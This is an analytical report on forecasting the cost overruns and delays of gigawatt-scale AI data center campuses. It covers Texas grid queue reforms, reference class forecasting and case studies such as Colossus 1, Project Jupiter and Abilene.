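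In Sweden, costs rose mostly before construction began, which suggests that surprises on the building site were not the main problem. A study of Italian projects that Eliasson cites found that costs rose mostly during construction, so the Swedish pattern may not apply elsewhere.

### Speculative requests for grid power

In Texas, developers have asked for far more electricity than they could plausibly use. The record demand on the state's main grid is 85.5 GW, set in August 2023 (The Texas Tribune, 2026). By late March 2026, large power users had asked to connect about 410 GW, 87% of it for data centers, according to *ERCOT Update*, a presentation to state senators by the grid operator's chief executive (Vegas, 2026). By June the total was about 474 GW (ERCOT, 2026), more than five times the record demand.

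Requesting a grid connection cost little compared with the value of getting one early. A developer who wants one 500 MW campus, but doesn't know where power will be available first, can request it at five sites and keep whichever succeeds. This adds 2.5 GW to the queue, 2 GW of which will never be built. Latitude Media reports that industry experts suspect hyperscalers and other large users of doing this, and Texas had no standard disclosure rules that would have exposed it.

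Duplicate requests for power aren't necessarily dishonest, because a request doesn't commit anyone to using the power. They are also poor evidence about whether the campus that goes ahead will be late, but they can distort official forecasts. In April 2026, ERCOT's preliminary forecast had peak demand reaching 368 GW in 2032, with more than 250 GW from large projects, according to The Texas Tribune.

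Speculative requests can also delay real campuses. Under the old system, ERCOT studied projects one at a time and didn't reserve capacity for them. When another project affected the same part of the grid, the earlier studies became invalid, and engineers had to repeat them for every project that wasn't yet running. Vegas warned that this could add years. *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (Billo, 2026), presented to ERCOT's board, reports that the process was designed for a queue of 40 to 50 projects, but ERCOT received 225 new requests in 2025 and another 198 in the first quarter of 2026. A developer who forecast an opening date from the length of a single study would have been too optimistic, even if that study finished on time.

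### How Texas Senate Bill 6 raises the cost of speculation

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025, partly to sort serious projects from speculative ones. It applies to new or expanded sites with a total demand above 75 MW. According to Mondaq, the developer must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show a legal right to the land, such as ownership or a lease, and disclose any "substantially similar" request it has made elsewhere. The bill text published by the Texas Legislature also requires a financial commitment but lets the state's utility commission set the amount per megawatt.

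A $100,000 fee is trivial for a gigawatt campus, but the financial commitment is larger. The rule that the commission proposed in March 2026 would require a developer to post $50,000 per megawatt in an early agreement, with only 20% of it refundable. For a gigawatt, that is $50 million, with $40 million at risk. A developer that signed such agreements for a gigawatt at each of five sites and then built on only one would lose about $160 million on the other four.

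Those terms should deter a small developer who hopes to secure a place in the queue and find a tenant later, but they may not deter a hyperscaler. A one-gigawatt campus costs roughly $30 billion, so $160 million would add only about half a percent and might be worth paying to open a few months earlier. For the richest companies, the disclosure requirement could matter more than the money, because grid planners can discount duplicates once they know about them.

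ERCOT has also begun to study projects together and to reserve capacity for those that qualify. In June 2026, the research arm of Enverus, an energy data company, estimated that 55 projects totaling 21.7 GW would enter the first joint study, called Batch Zero, and that 62 projects totaling 37 GW would probably have to wait for later rounds (Haubert 2026, *ERCOT Large Load*). The 55 projects make up less than 5% of the capacity in the June queue.

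Yet one utility, AEP Texas, had reported 41 GW of contracted demand through 2030 that met the bill's requirements, according to Data Center Frontier. The figures aren't directly comparable, since a project can have a contract with its utility and still miss the first study. AEP warned that the timing would depend on available resources, so even a contract is weak evidence of when a project will open.

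In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request to connect to the Texas grid. Projects that failed to disclose their owners and finances could lose access to the grid, according to Patel (2026) in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. ERCOT sent utilities its conditional Batch Zero decisions on September 3, according to *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026), a client note from the law firm Baker Botts. Developers had three business days to dispute a changed classification.

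### What AI builders gain and lose by promising too much

Developers also have reasons to exaggerate that are unrelated to the grid queue. A new campus needs land, permits, power, loans and a tenant, and the parties providing them would each like the others to commit first. Announcing a gigawatt of capacity by 2027 may help persuade a lender that a tenant will come, a tenant that power will be available, and a county that the jobs are real. AI labs may also announce huge campuses to discourage rivals from investing or to convince suppliers to expand. These motives are plausible but hard to prove from outside, because an honest company with an ambitious plan would make much the same announcement.

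The main restraint on optimistic forecasts is that somebody has to pay when a campus is late. A hyperscaler that builds with its own money gains nothing by deceiving itself about the cost. Depending on the lease, a developer that rents out its buildings may owe penalties for late delivery or lose the tenant, so it has good reason to put a cautious date in the lease, even if its press release gives an ambitious one. Where both dates are public, the one in the lease is probably the better guide to what the developer expects.

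Companies that mislead investors also risk lawsuits. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that transport forecasters in Australia and the United States have faced lawsuits over misleading forecasts. But US securities law protects many corporate forecasts that come with adequate warnings, and a missed date doesn't prove that anyone lied. The threat of a lawsuit therefore probably deters false claims about the present, such as that a site already has power, more than it deters optimistic dates.

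Spending its own money doesn't fully protect a company from misrepresentation, because its employees' interests may differ from its own. A manager who proposes a site may benefit if headquarters chooses it, and if the site opens late, the manager may already have moved to another job.

The selection effect is even harder to avoid because it requires no deceit. Suppose a hyperscaler compares ten sites that would each take 30 months, and its honest estimates have a standard deviation of six months. If it picks the site with the shortest estimate, it will expect to wait about 21 months, and the campus will open about nine months late. Anyone who tries to predict which announced campus will be largest in 2027 has a similar problem, because the campus at the top of the list is more likely than the others to have an overly optimistic schedule.

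## Which past projects AI campuses should be compared with

A forecaster who distrusts a developer's schedule can set it aside and look at how similar projects turned out. Psychologists call this the outside view, and reference class forecasting is a procedure for applying it. It works whether past overruns came from optimism, deceit or selection, as long as the new project's planners are about as prone to them. Deciding which projects are similar is the difficult part.

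### How reference class forecasting works

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes three steps for forecasting a project's cost. First, the forecaster chooses a class of finished projects that is large enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable. Second, the forecaster collects each project's estimated and actual cost and ranks the overruns from smallest to largest. Third, the forecaster places the new project in that distribution. Unless there is evidence that the new project differs from the others, the forecaster treats it as a random draw and adds an uplift to its estimate, a percentage large enough to cover a chosen share of the past overruns.

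In 2004, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi used overruns on past transport projects to work out how much the UK's Department for Transport should add to the cost estimates for new ones. Among 172 road projects, half had overruns of no more than about 15%, and 80% had overruns of no more than 32%. A road estimated at £100 million therefore needs a budget of about £115 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £132 million for an 80% chance. For rail, the equivalent additions were 40% and 57%.

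The method was first used in practice for a tram line in Edinburgh. The line's promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup replaced that allowance with the uplifts for rail, and calculated that the project would need a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, or £400 million for an 80% chance. Those figures were probably still too low, because the uplifts were meant for projects at the final decision to build, and the tram line was at an earlier stage.

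The level of confidence a budget needs depends on who pays. Flyvbjerg recommends a 50% chance of staying within budget for investors with many projects, who can offset an overrun on one with savings on another, and 80% or more for a single project with no further source of money. A hyperscaler resembles the first case, and a developer that has borrowed to build one campus resembles the second. Because overruns have a fat tail, however, even the hyperscaler should budget for the mean overrun rather than the median. A drawback of a large reserve is that builders tend to spend it.

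### A $44 billion campus in four classes

Suppose a company budgets $44 billion for a campus with a gigawatt of server power, which was Epoch AI's typical cost in late 2025. The mean overruns from Flyvbjerg's June 2026 sample give four very different forecasts:

| Reference class | Mean cost overrun | Forecast cost |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | $44.4 billion |
| Buildings | 58% | $69.5 billion |
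| IT | 73% | $76.1 billion |
| Nuclear power | 120% | $96.8 billion |

The highest and lowest forecasts differ by $52 billion, which is more than the original budget. The forecast here depends almost entirely on the choice of reference class, which *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), a later account of the method, describes as both art and science.

The cost estimate also depends on the level of confidence. The Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* gives uplifts for buildings of 13% at the 50% level and 84% at the 80% level, which would make the campus cost $49.7 billion or $81 billion. The mean overrun for buildings also varies by source, from 44% in the department's report, which leaves out the most extreme projects, to 52% in Budzier and Flyvbjerg's table and 62% in *How Big Things Get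 Done*.

A bigger problem is that all these forecasts treat the campus as a single construction project. About $30 billion of the $44 billion pays for IT hardware, which the company buys from a supplier. Unexpected trouble with the foundations doesn't make the chips more expensive. Applying the 58% overrun for buildings to just the other $14 billion adds $8.1 billion, or 18% of the budget for the whole campus. Chip prices may still rise before the company orders, but the budgets of museums and skyscrapers don't help predict that.

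The IT class is also a poor match for the hardware, because it consists mostly of software projects, with an average budget of $6.6 million. But like a campus, these projects have many interdependent components that have to work together at the end. The class is therefore somewhat relevant to getting tens of thousands of chips to run as one cluster, but not to the price of the chips.

Finished gigawatt campuses would be the best comparison, but there are too few of them; fewer than 20 projects is too small a sample, according to the Department for Transport's report. Ordinary data centers are the next best choice. Atif Ansar, an Oxford researcher with data on them, said in Telecom Ramblings' *Industry Spotlight* (2025) that those finished by 2022 were on average 34% late but only 6% over budget, and that later ones had done worse, particularly on cost. With these averages, the $44 billion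 campus would cost $46.6 billion, and a campus planned to take 24 months would take 32.

Ansar's figures come from Foresight, a company he co-founded that sells scheduling software to data center builders, so it has a commercial interest in delays. Outsiders can't check its data, and the projects were much smaller than a gigawatt campus. Still, the pattern is interesting because schedules overran by more than costs, while megaprojects tend to do the reverse. If it holds for AI campuses, forecasts of training compute would probably be further off than budgets.

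### One-off projects and platforms

Optimists think a campus is more like a solar farm than a nuclear plant. A campus has many near-identical halls, so a crew can learn from the first and build the next faster. Factories can assemble and test much of the electrical and cooling equipment before it reaches the site. The largest cloud companies have also built data centers for many years. Ansar told Fierce Network (*Optimism could kill the data center boom*) that the projects are similar enough for builders to plan one carefully and reuse its schedule.

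A campus can also earn money before it is finished, while a dam that is 90% complete generates no power. If the last two of eight equal buildings open a year late, the company still has three-quarters of its planned capacity during that year. This advantage is smaller if all eight buildings depend on the same substation or gas plant, since one problem there can delay them all.

Ansar and Flyvbjerg (2022), in *How to Solve Big Problems*, provide the most direct evidence for building in repeated units. They distinguish bespoke projects, which somebody designs as one-offs, from platforms, whose parts and methods the builder reuses and improves. To compare the two, they collected data on 181 NASA missions, which they treat as bespoke, and 22 missions by the rocket company SpaceX, which they treat as a platform. They had cost overruns for 118 and 16 of these:

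| | NASA | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost overrun | 90% | 1.1% |
| Median cost overrun | 46% | 1.5% |
| Share over budget | 9 in 10 | 5 in 10 |
| Mean time from go-ahead to launch | 82 months | 49 months |

However, Ansar and Flyvbjerg measured NASA's cost overruns against the estimate at the final investment decision, and SpaceX's against the price it bid to customers. They acknowledge that this favors SpaceX but argue that the difference in overruns is too large to be an accounting effect, partly because SpaceX couldn't have charged a tenth of its true costs and stayed solvent.

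That argument supports their claim that SpaceX is cheaper, but it gives little support to the comparison of overruns. Under a fixed-price contract, the customer pays roughly the agreed amount even if the supplier spends far more than it planned. The 1.1% figure may therefore be a poor measure of how well SpaceX predicted its own costs. A company that rents a campus at a fixed price could likewise stay exactly on budget while its landlord lost a lot of money. NASA also builds one-of-a-kind scientific probes, which would be hard to price under any strategy.

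The wider data are more persuasive. Ansar and Flyvbjerg count solar and wind farms, battery storage, transmission lines and pipelines as platforms, and Budzier and Flyvbjerg report mean cost overruns of 14% or less for all five. But pumped hydro plants, which engineers have to fit to a particular landscape, average only 11%. So repetition probably helps, but it isn't the only way to stay near a budget. Researchers who already know which types of project did well may also be more inclined to call them platforms.

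Informed Infrastructure's *Research from Saïd Business School shows how to slash the cost* lists Tesla's first Gigafactory, a battery plant in Nevada, as one of Flyvbjerg's five best megaprojects. The Gigafactory is a huge building full of expensive machinery, so it resembles an AI campus more than a rocket does, but a project from a list of successes is weak evidence of how such projects usually turn out.

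### Colossus 1 and its gas turbines

The fastest-built large AI site is probably Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's xAI. In 2024, xAI took over a closed Electrolux appliance factory and filled it with 100,000 H100 chips in 122 days, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster* by measuredai. Other companies needed about 15 months for large training clusters, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

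Bisnow also gives the site's capacity as 300 MW, but that probably includes a later expansion. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so with Epoch AI's multipliers, 100,000 of them need only about 170 MW of facility power.

xAI saved time by reusing a building and by bringing in gas turbines instead of waiting for enough grid power. It had no air permits for the turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* gives a detailed timeline, though the center isn't neutral, since it represents xAI's opponents in court. The turbines began to arrive soon after the city's chamber of commerce announced the project in June 2024, and xAI applied for a permit for 15 of them in January 2025. In April, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at the site, and thermal images showed that more than 30 were running.

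The county's health department said temporary turbines didn't need a permit. In June 2025 the civil rights organization NAACP threatened to sue. xAI then removed all but 15 turbines, and the county permitted those in July, as Oil & Gas Watch reports in *Natural gas power grab for Musk AI data center in Memphis*. By then Colossus 1 had been operating for about a year. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that even temporary turbines require permits.

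The dispute has since moved to Colossus 2, xAI's next site, which gets power from turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In April 2026 the NAACP sued over 27 turbines there, seeking penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). A federal judge has refused to dismiss the case (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

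Such a fine would hardly discourage a company in a hurry. Catherine Hunt Ryan, a division president at the engineering contractor Bechtel, estimates that a gigawatt AI data center earns $29 million a day (Bermudez 2026, *Not Your Grandfather's Data Center*). The fine would be less than half a percent of that. An order to switch off the turbines, which the NAACP requested in May 2026, would cost the company far more.

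Colossus 1 shows how fast a company can install chips if it already has a building and doesn't wait for permits. It is a poor guide to a campus that starts on empty land. A project that is built quickly can also still finish later than planned.

Occam Edge's *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma* compared 18 off-grid power projects, some of them for data centers, and gave Colossus 1 a low score for standardization because of its permitting. The most standardized third of the projects were about two months late on average, and the least standardized third were about ten months late. These results are only suggestive because each third contains just six projects. Four of the six most standardized projects were on time, compared with two of the six least standardized. Occam Edge also devised the scoring system itself and sells assessments of project risk.

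### What makes a campus harder to build

Pessimists reply that a gigawatt campus is more than a row of data halls. Hunt Ryan describes it as a system that may include a power plant, substations and water treatment, all of which have to work with the computers. Her company, Bechtel, sells the engineering that complicated projects need, so she has a reason to emphasize this. But even an experienced data center builder will find some of the work unfamiliar. DataBank, a data center company, used to need at most 750 workers on a site and now expects to need 4,000 to 5,000 at one Texas campus (Tolomia 2026, *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag*).

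The jump in scale is especially large for record-setting sites. If the record for computing capacity doubles every seven months, a campus planned today that sets the record in two years will have about eleven times the capacity of today's largest site. Some of this growth comes from faster chips rather than bigger sites, but the developer still has little experience building anything comparable.

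Some developers have little experience. Budzier and Flyvbjerg blame part of the Olympics' poor record on an "Eternal Beginner Syndrome", because nearly every host city is organizing its first Games. A first-time campus developer has the same problem, though it can hire an experienced contractor.

The Olympics also have a fixed opening date, so organizers who fall behind usually have to spend more. AI companies can open late, but at $29 million a day in lost revenue, a month's delay costs about $870 million. Spending an extra $300 million to avoid that delay could be sensible, even though it would count as a cost overrun.

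Another difficulty is that chip designs change faster than buildings. Hunt Ryan expects the shell of a campus to stand for 30 to 40 years and the computers inside to last four to six. If a new chip arrives partway through construction, the eighth hall may not be a copy of the first. The crux of the disagreement is probably how much the builder can reuse from one chip generation to the next. The campus is still a platform if only the racks and some pipes change, but the builder is starting on a new design if the electrical and cooling systems change too.

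On-site power has even fewer precedents. Mississippi regulators have approved 41 turbines at xAI's Southaven plant, which will supply computers whose power demand can rise and fall sharply. Some developers also hope to use small nuclear reactors. Each turbine may be a standard product, but using an on-site plant to run a gigawatt of AI chips with little help from the grid is new.

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* suggests that one-off designs and hurried decisions cause extreme overruns, and that modular designs and slower planning can prevent them, though its data don't prove this. AI companies often use modular designs but plan quickly, which could make their overruns worse.

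One campus may already have a severe cost overrun. The developer Related Digital estimated the cost of a site in Saline Township, Michigan, at $7 billion in 2025, then announced $16 billion of financing for it in April 2026. The second figure is 129% higher, which is about the same as the average nuclear overrun. The company did not explain the difference, and the two figures may not cover the same things.

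### A class for each part

The two sides are largely describing different parts of the same campus, so it makes sense to compare each part with its own class of past projects. For the buildings, HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, which advises British officials, distinguishes standard from non-standard designs. For power, *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for a Canadian inquiry into a dam, lists mean overruns in cost and time.

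| Part of the campus | Closest class | Cost overrun | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a proven building | Standard buildings | up to 24% | up to 4% |
| First building of a new design | Non-standard buildings | up to 51% | up to 39% |
| New power lines | Transmission | 8% | 8% |
| On-site solar | Solar power | 1% | 0% |
| On-site gas plant | Conventional power plants | 31% | 36% |
| On-site reactor | Nuclear power | 122% | 65% |

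The figures for buildings are the top of the Treasury's recommended range, which is based on a 2002 study of British public projects. The other figures are means. The figures for power lines cover construction but not the wait for permission to connect. No class of past projects is a good comparison for chips and servers, because their cost depends on the market and the terms of the order, and their delivery date depends on the supplier.

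A cost overrun on one part raises the total in proportion to that part's budget, but a building can't open until its last essential part is ready. Hunt Ryan estimates that a gigawatt of dedicated generation costs a little over $2 billion to engineer and build. If a $2 billion gas plant went 31% over budget, it would add only about $0.6 billion, or 1.4%, to the cost of a $44 billion campus. But if the plant was due in two years and took 36% longer, it would be almost nine months late, and a campus that couldn't run without it would lose about $7.6 billion in revenue.

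Because most of the money buys hardware, a forecaster should expect a fairly small percentage overrun in a campus's total cost unless chip prices jump. The forecaster should base the opening date on the riskiest part that the computers can't run without. For a campus that copies a proven design and already has grid power, the standard building class is a reasonable comparison. For one that depends on its own gas plant, conventional power plants are a better guide. A campus that waits for a new reactor should be compared with nuclear power projects, even if its halls go up quickly.

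## How a campus is built and where its schedule slips

Getting from a land purchase to a finished data center can take more than four years, as Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros note in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (2026). They wrote it for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data center capacity forecasts. Constructing and equipping the building may take only about a year. Permits, power and electrical equipment take up most of the rest, so developers work on them at the same time, and a serious delay to any one can hold up the opening.

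### From bare land to running chips

A developer starts by securing land and applying for local approval. Cloudburst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, announced a 1.2 GW campus in February 2025 and got county approval 14 months later. It originally promised the first 50 MW by the third quarter of 2026, but by June 2026 it had not started work on the building's shell.

Getting power often takes the longest. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a grid connection grew from 2 years to as much as 7, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. (Cleanview sells data on energy projects, and the article promotes one of its reports.) Knuhtsen and colleagues put the wait at 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas.

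Generating power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection, but the equipment also has waiting lists. The most efficient gas plants use combined-cycle turbines, which can take seven years to arrive. Many developers have therefore bought smaller machines, such as ship engines, turbines derived from jet engines, and fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction. All of these need a gas supply, and most need an air permit.

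The campus also needs transformers, which lower the voltage of the incoming power, and switchgear, which distributes it and cuts it off when there is a fault. Most critical electrical equipment takes more than a year to arrive, and several large manufacturers have no free capacity on their main lines for three to four years. One small transformer part has a lead time of three to five years. New factories won't ease the shortage soon. Hitachi Energy, for example, announced an American plant in September 2025 but doesn't expect to open it until 2028.

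Once the shell is up, workers install the chillers, pipes, cables and backup power. Engineers then commission the building, which means testing each system and checking that they all work together, for example when the main power fails. Epoch AI assumes that all of this, plus installing the chips, takes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation. The first two buildings at Abilene took about 12 months from the start of vertical construction to operation, so if that assumption holds, the shell took about seven months.

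| Step | Recent duration or lead time | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Local approval | 14 months at Cloudburst | After the developer has chosen the land |
| Air permit for on-site power | 6 days at Abilene, over a year at Project Jupiter | In parallel |
| Grid connection | Up to 7–10 years in crowded areas | In parallel |
| On-site generators | Up to 7 years for combined-cycle turbines | In parallel |
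| Transformers and switchgear | Usually over 1 year, sometimes 3–4 | In parallel |
| Chip order | Depends on the supplier | In parallel |
| Shell | About 7 months | In parallel with the orders |
| Fit-out, commissioning and chip installation | About 5 months | After the shell, once the equipment arrives |

Working in parallel saves a lot of time. Suppose the transformers take two years to arrive and the building takes one. A developer who orders the transformers after finishing the building needs three years, while one who orders them on the first day of construction needs two. Hyperscalers order such equipment even earlier, while they are still planning the project. But they then have to commit money before they know whether the rest of the project will work out. Buyers of on-site generators, for example, now typically pay 10–15% up front to hold a place in the queue.

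Parallel work also makes it harder to see which step will cause a delay. Planners look for the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that determines the earliest possible finish. Steps outside it can run a little late without delaying the opening.

FTI Consulting's *Five Key Causes of Delay in Data Centre Projects* (2024) describes a data center the firm advised on, which the builders handed over 131 days late. A simple schedule showed only that the fit-out had taken too long. A more detailed one showed that late uninterruptible power supplies, which keep servers running when the main supply fails, had delayed the fit-out. The planners had expected this equipment to arrive with time to spare, so it wasn't on their critical path, but it arrived late enough to use up all of its slack.

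### The odds that every track finishes on time

Suppose a campus can open only when five tracks of work are complete: permits, power, electrical equipment, the building and the chips. Each track has an 80% chance of finishing on time, and the tracks are independent, so a delay to one says nothing about the others. The chance that all five finish on time is

0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

The campus will therefore be late about two times out of three, even though each track's manager can correctly report that their track will probably be on time. For the campus to have an 80% chance of finishing on time, each track would need a chance of almost 96%.

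Delays on parallel tracks aren't added together, because the campus is finished when its last track is. Even so, the campus's average delay is much longer than a single track's. If a late track is always six months late, each track is 1.2 months late on average, but the campus is four months late on average.

In practice, delays on different tracks often share a cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a problem that delays all five tracks, such as a lawsuit against the whole project, and that each track's other problems are independent. If each track still has an 80% chance overall of finishing on time, the chance that all five do rises from 33% to 50%. If the tracks were always on time or late together, it would be 80%.

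Positive correlation makes an on-time opening more likely because the delays overlap and so affect fewer campuses. But it also raises the chance of the worst outcome, in which all five tracks are late, from 0.03% if they are independent to 10% with the shared problem. When all five are late, a manager can't rescue one track by borrowing workers from another that is ahead of schedule.

Negative correlation between the tracks lowers the chance of an on-time opening. If managers often fix one track by taking workers from another, that chance could fall below 33%.

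The 80% is only an illustration, and a track with a lot of slack may have a much better chance of finishing on time. The calculation also treats a one-day delay the same as a one-year delay and assumes that the whole campus opens at once, whereas most campuses open one building at a time. Still, a developer who estimates each track separately and then announces the latest of the five dates will probably be too optimistic, even if each estimate is sound.

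### Two new developers: Nebius and Core Scientific

Nebius, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, is building a 300 MW campus in New Jersey to serve Microsoft. The developer, DataOne, had never built a data center in the United States. In March 2025 it planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months by using precast concrete and factory-built parts.

Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed what happened from company statements and satellite images. Late deliveries from a few suppliers added two months. The shell went up quickly, but the mechanical and electrical work took far longer. In September 2025 a DataOne executive said delivery was imminent, while the images showed workers installing only enough chillers for 25 MW. That first half was ready around October. In mid-December, workers were still installing the chillers for the second half, and the campus had about 25 MW running, compared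 with the 100 MW DataOne had promised by the end of the year.

SemiAnalysis estimates that the full 50 MW was ready in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months. That is 150–175% over the four-month plan. But DataOne's public targets in March 2025 were 25 MW by July and 50 MW by September, and the overrun against that six-month schedule is only about 67–83%. Ten or eleven months is still fast by industry standards, so DataOne's methods probably sped up construction, though by much less than it had hoped.

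The campus's power supply may cause a longer delay. Nebius and DataOne secured 400 MW of engines from a ship-engine manufacturer, but by mid-2026 they had repeatedly failed to get an air permit for them. If they can't get a permit as a minor source of pollution, they will have to apply for one as a major source, which Cleanview expects would take years.

Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, had a wider range of problems. Its tenant is CoreWeave, another cloud company that rents out AI chips. In its third-quarter 2024 results, Core Scientific said it planned to start delivering capacity to CoreWeave across several sites, including Denton, by the end of June 2025. A quarter later, it announced a 70 MW expansion at Denton and disclosed permitting problems, which it said the two companies had resolved. It also said that changes to Nvidia's GB200, a system of Blackwell chips, had forced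 it to redesign parts of its infrastructure. Its new target was to deliver 250 MW to CoreWeave by the end of 2025.

In mid-2025 Core Scientific reported further delays from weather and construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that a transformer explosion also contributed. On October 29, 2025, two months before the deadline, satellite images showed that several buildings at Denton had no chillers, and SemiAnalysis concluded that Core Scientific would miss its target.

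Some of these delays were probably related. A change to the chips can force a change to the cooling, and an expansion can require new permits. Better planning would have allowed for bad weather and late equipment, as Knuhtsen and colleagues argue, but it might not have helped much with the chip redesign. Their article features delays that SemiAnalysis predicted correctly, so it provides little evidence of how often the firm is wrong.

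### Project Jupiter's permits and pipeline

Project Jupiter, in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is a Stargate site with about 2.5 GW of planned power. Stack Infrastructure, a developer owned by Blue Owl, is building it with BorderPlex Digital Assets. Oracle will be the tenant and OpenAI the user. The campus has no grid connection to use until its own power plant is ready, and the plant needs an air permit and a gas pipeline.

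The developers applied in November 2025 to build two gas plants. A plant that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year is a major source and needs a stricter permit. The developers asked for limits of 248.90 tons for one plant and 249.97 tons for the other. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and considered the proposed limits too close to the threshold to enforce. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 public comments, the officials postponed their decision from April 22 to July 21 and ordered a hearing.

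The developers had trouble buying the equipment too. Their application for one of the plants listed 34 turbines of two makes, "depending on availability for purchase". On April 27, Oracle (2026) announced that it would replace the turbines with up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells. Oracle said the change would cut nitrogen oxide emissions by about 92%, but the developers had to submit a new application, with another 30 days for public comment.

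Fuel cells need gas as well, and the pipeline meant to supply it also ran into problems. It would be only 17 miles long and cost $60 million, according to News From The States, while the developers have discussed investing up to $165 billion in the campus. The pipeline company, Transwestern, had agreed to have it running by August 15, 2026. In March, the state's land commissioner refused to let it cross state land. Federal regulators then objected because Transwestern lacked a sign-off from the state's historic preservation office. Transwestern missed the deadline to fix this and in May lost access to the fast approval process it had applied for.

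A full federal review takes 18 to 24 months, according to ServerNews, a Russian trade publication summarizing a SemiAnalysis update. Trucks could bring in liquefied gas in the meantime, but only enough for 100–200 MW, and even 100 MW would require about 55 tankers a day. In July the land commissioner refused the route again. A month later, Transwestern moved the pipeline's opening to February 1, 2027 (The Next Web, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*, 2026).

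Forecasts for the campus have differed by years:

| When | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Epoch AI | Whole campus complete in late 2028 |
| June 10, 2026 | Oracle | Delivery to the customer in the first half of 2027 |
| June 18, 2026 | SemiAnalysis | First power in 2029 |

Some of the disagreement is about definitions, since Oracle may have meant the first building and Epoch AI meant all four. But Oracle's date is hard to believe if it includes full power. A federal review that began in mid-May 2026 and took 18 to 24 months would end between November 2027 and May 2028, and Transwestern could build the pipeline only after that. SemiAnalysis's date is more plausible, although a quick review and fast construction might allow some power in late 2028.

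News since then has mostly supported the pessimists. New Mexico's supreme court halted the air permit process in August (Davis, 2026, *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused*) and let it resume on September 17 (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). A week later, Oracle sent Blue Owl's unit a "force majeure" notice, which companies use when events beyond their control may prevent them from meeting a contract. Oracle cited a possible delay in securing power (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays*). The report gave the planned opening as 2028, and Oracle said the same day that the project remained on schedule.

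In October, Project Jupiter's developers had still not started building its power plant because they were waiting for the air permit (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). On November 5, Gentin reported that the state and the developers had asked to postpone the permit hearing (2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality*). It was the first time the developers had wanted to slow the process. By then, the project's finished buildings had no power.

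Project Jupiter's tracks were linked. Local opposition slowed both the air permit and the pipeline, which could not go ahead without the permit. Putting up the buildings faster would not have brought the opening forward.

### Abilene, New Carlisle and the choice of power

Abilene had a much easier start. Its developer, Crusoe, applied for a permit for a 360 MW gas plant in August 2024 and received the permit six days later. Vertical construction of the first two buildings began in September 2024, with thousands of people working around the clock. A year later Crusoe announced that both were operational, which made this the fastest build Cleanview had recorded.

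Construction of the next two buildings began in March 2025, and their permits gave March 2026 as the completion date. They were still not online in June 2026, so they had taken at least 15 months instead of the planned 12, an overrun of at least 25%. In its *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI moved its estimate for the seventh and eighth buildings from July to November 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that the second building was not fully operational until late December 2025, about 15 months after vertical construction began. By June 2026, the later buildings had taken about the same time, so they were behind schedule but not clearly slower than the first pair. They also showed no sign of getting faster, which seems to contradict the idea that a crew speeds up with each copy of a building. After the first buildings opened, faults in power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time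 during the first winter, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites.

Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which uses grid power, began construction at around the same time as Abilene but grew much faster. Amazon finished the first 500 MW in June 2025, and Cleanview estimates from satellite images that the site passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much. Crusoe's on-site power was also expensive. Its chief executive said its data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips, which is about twice what Cleanview considers typical for a powered shell.

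Cleanview is right that the first gigawatt campus used grid power, but that doesn't prove on-site power is slower in general. Amazon had built many data centers, while Crusoe had never built a large one. Abilene also uses some grid power, and it isn't clear that its gas plant delayed the later buildings. The comparison starts at construction, so it leaves out any time Amazon spent waiting for the utility beforehand. Amazon may have chosen New Carlisle because it could get power there quickly.

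On-site power adds more tracks that can go wrong. A developer who relies on the grid has to wait for the utility, while one who builds a gas plant needs an air permit, a gas supply and generators, and then has to keep the plant stable as the chips' demand for power rises and falls. In the earlier example, replacing one power track with three would bring the total to seven and lower the chance that all of them finish on time from 33% to 21%. This exaggerates the difference, since a grid connection also has several parts, but the utility usually has long experience managing them.

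On-site power may still have been the right choice for Project Jupiter, despite the delays. If its first power arrives in 2029, roughly three to four years after the developers applied for their first air permits, that will be much faster than a grid connection that took seven years. On-site power can therefore be the fastest option and still miss its promised date by years. Where a utility can supply a gigawatt within a year or two, as seems to have happened at New Carlisle, the grid is probably faster and more predictable.

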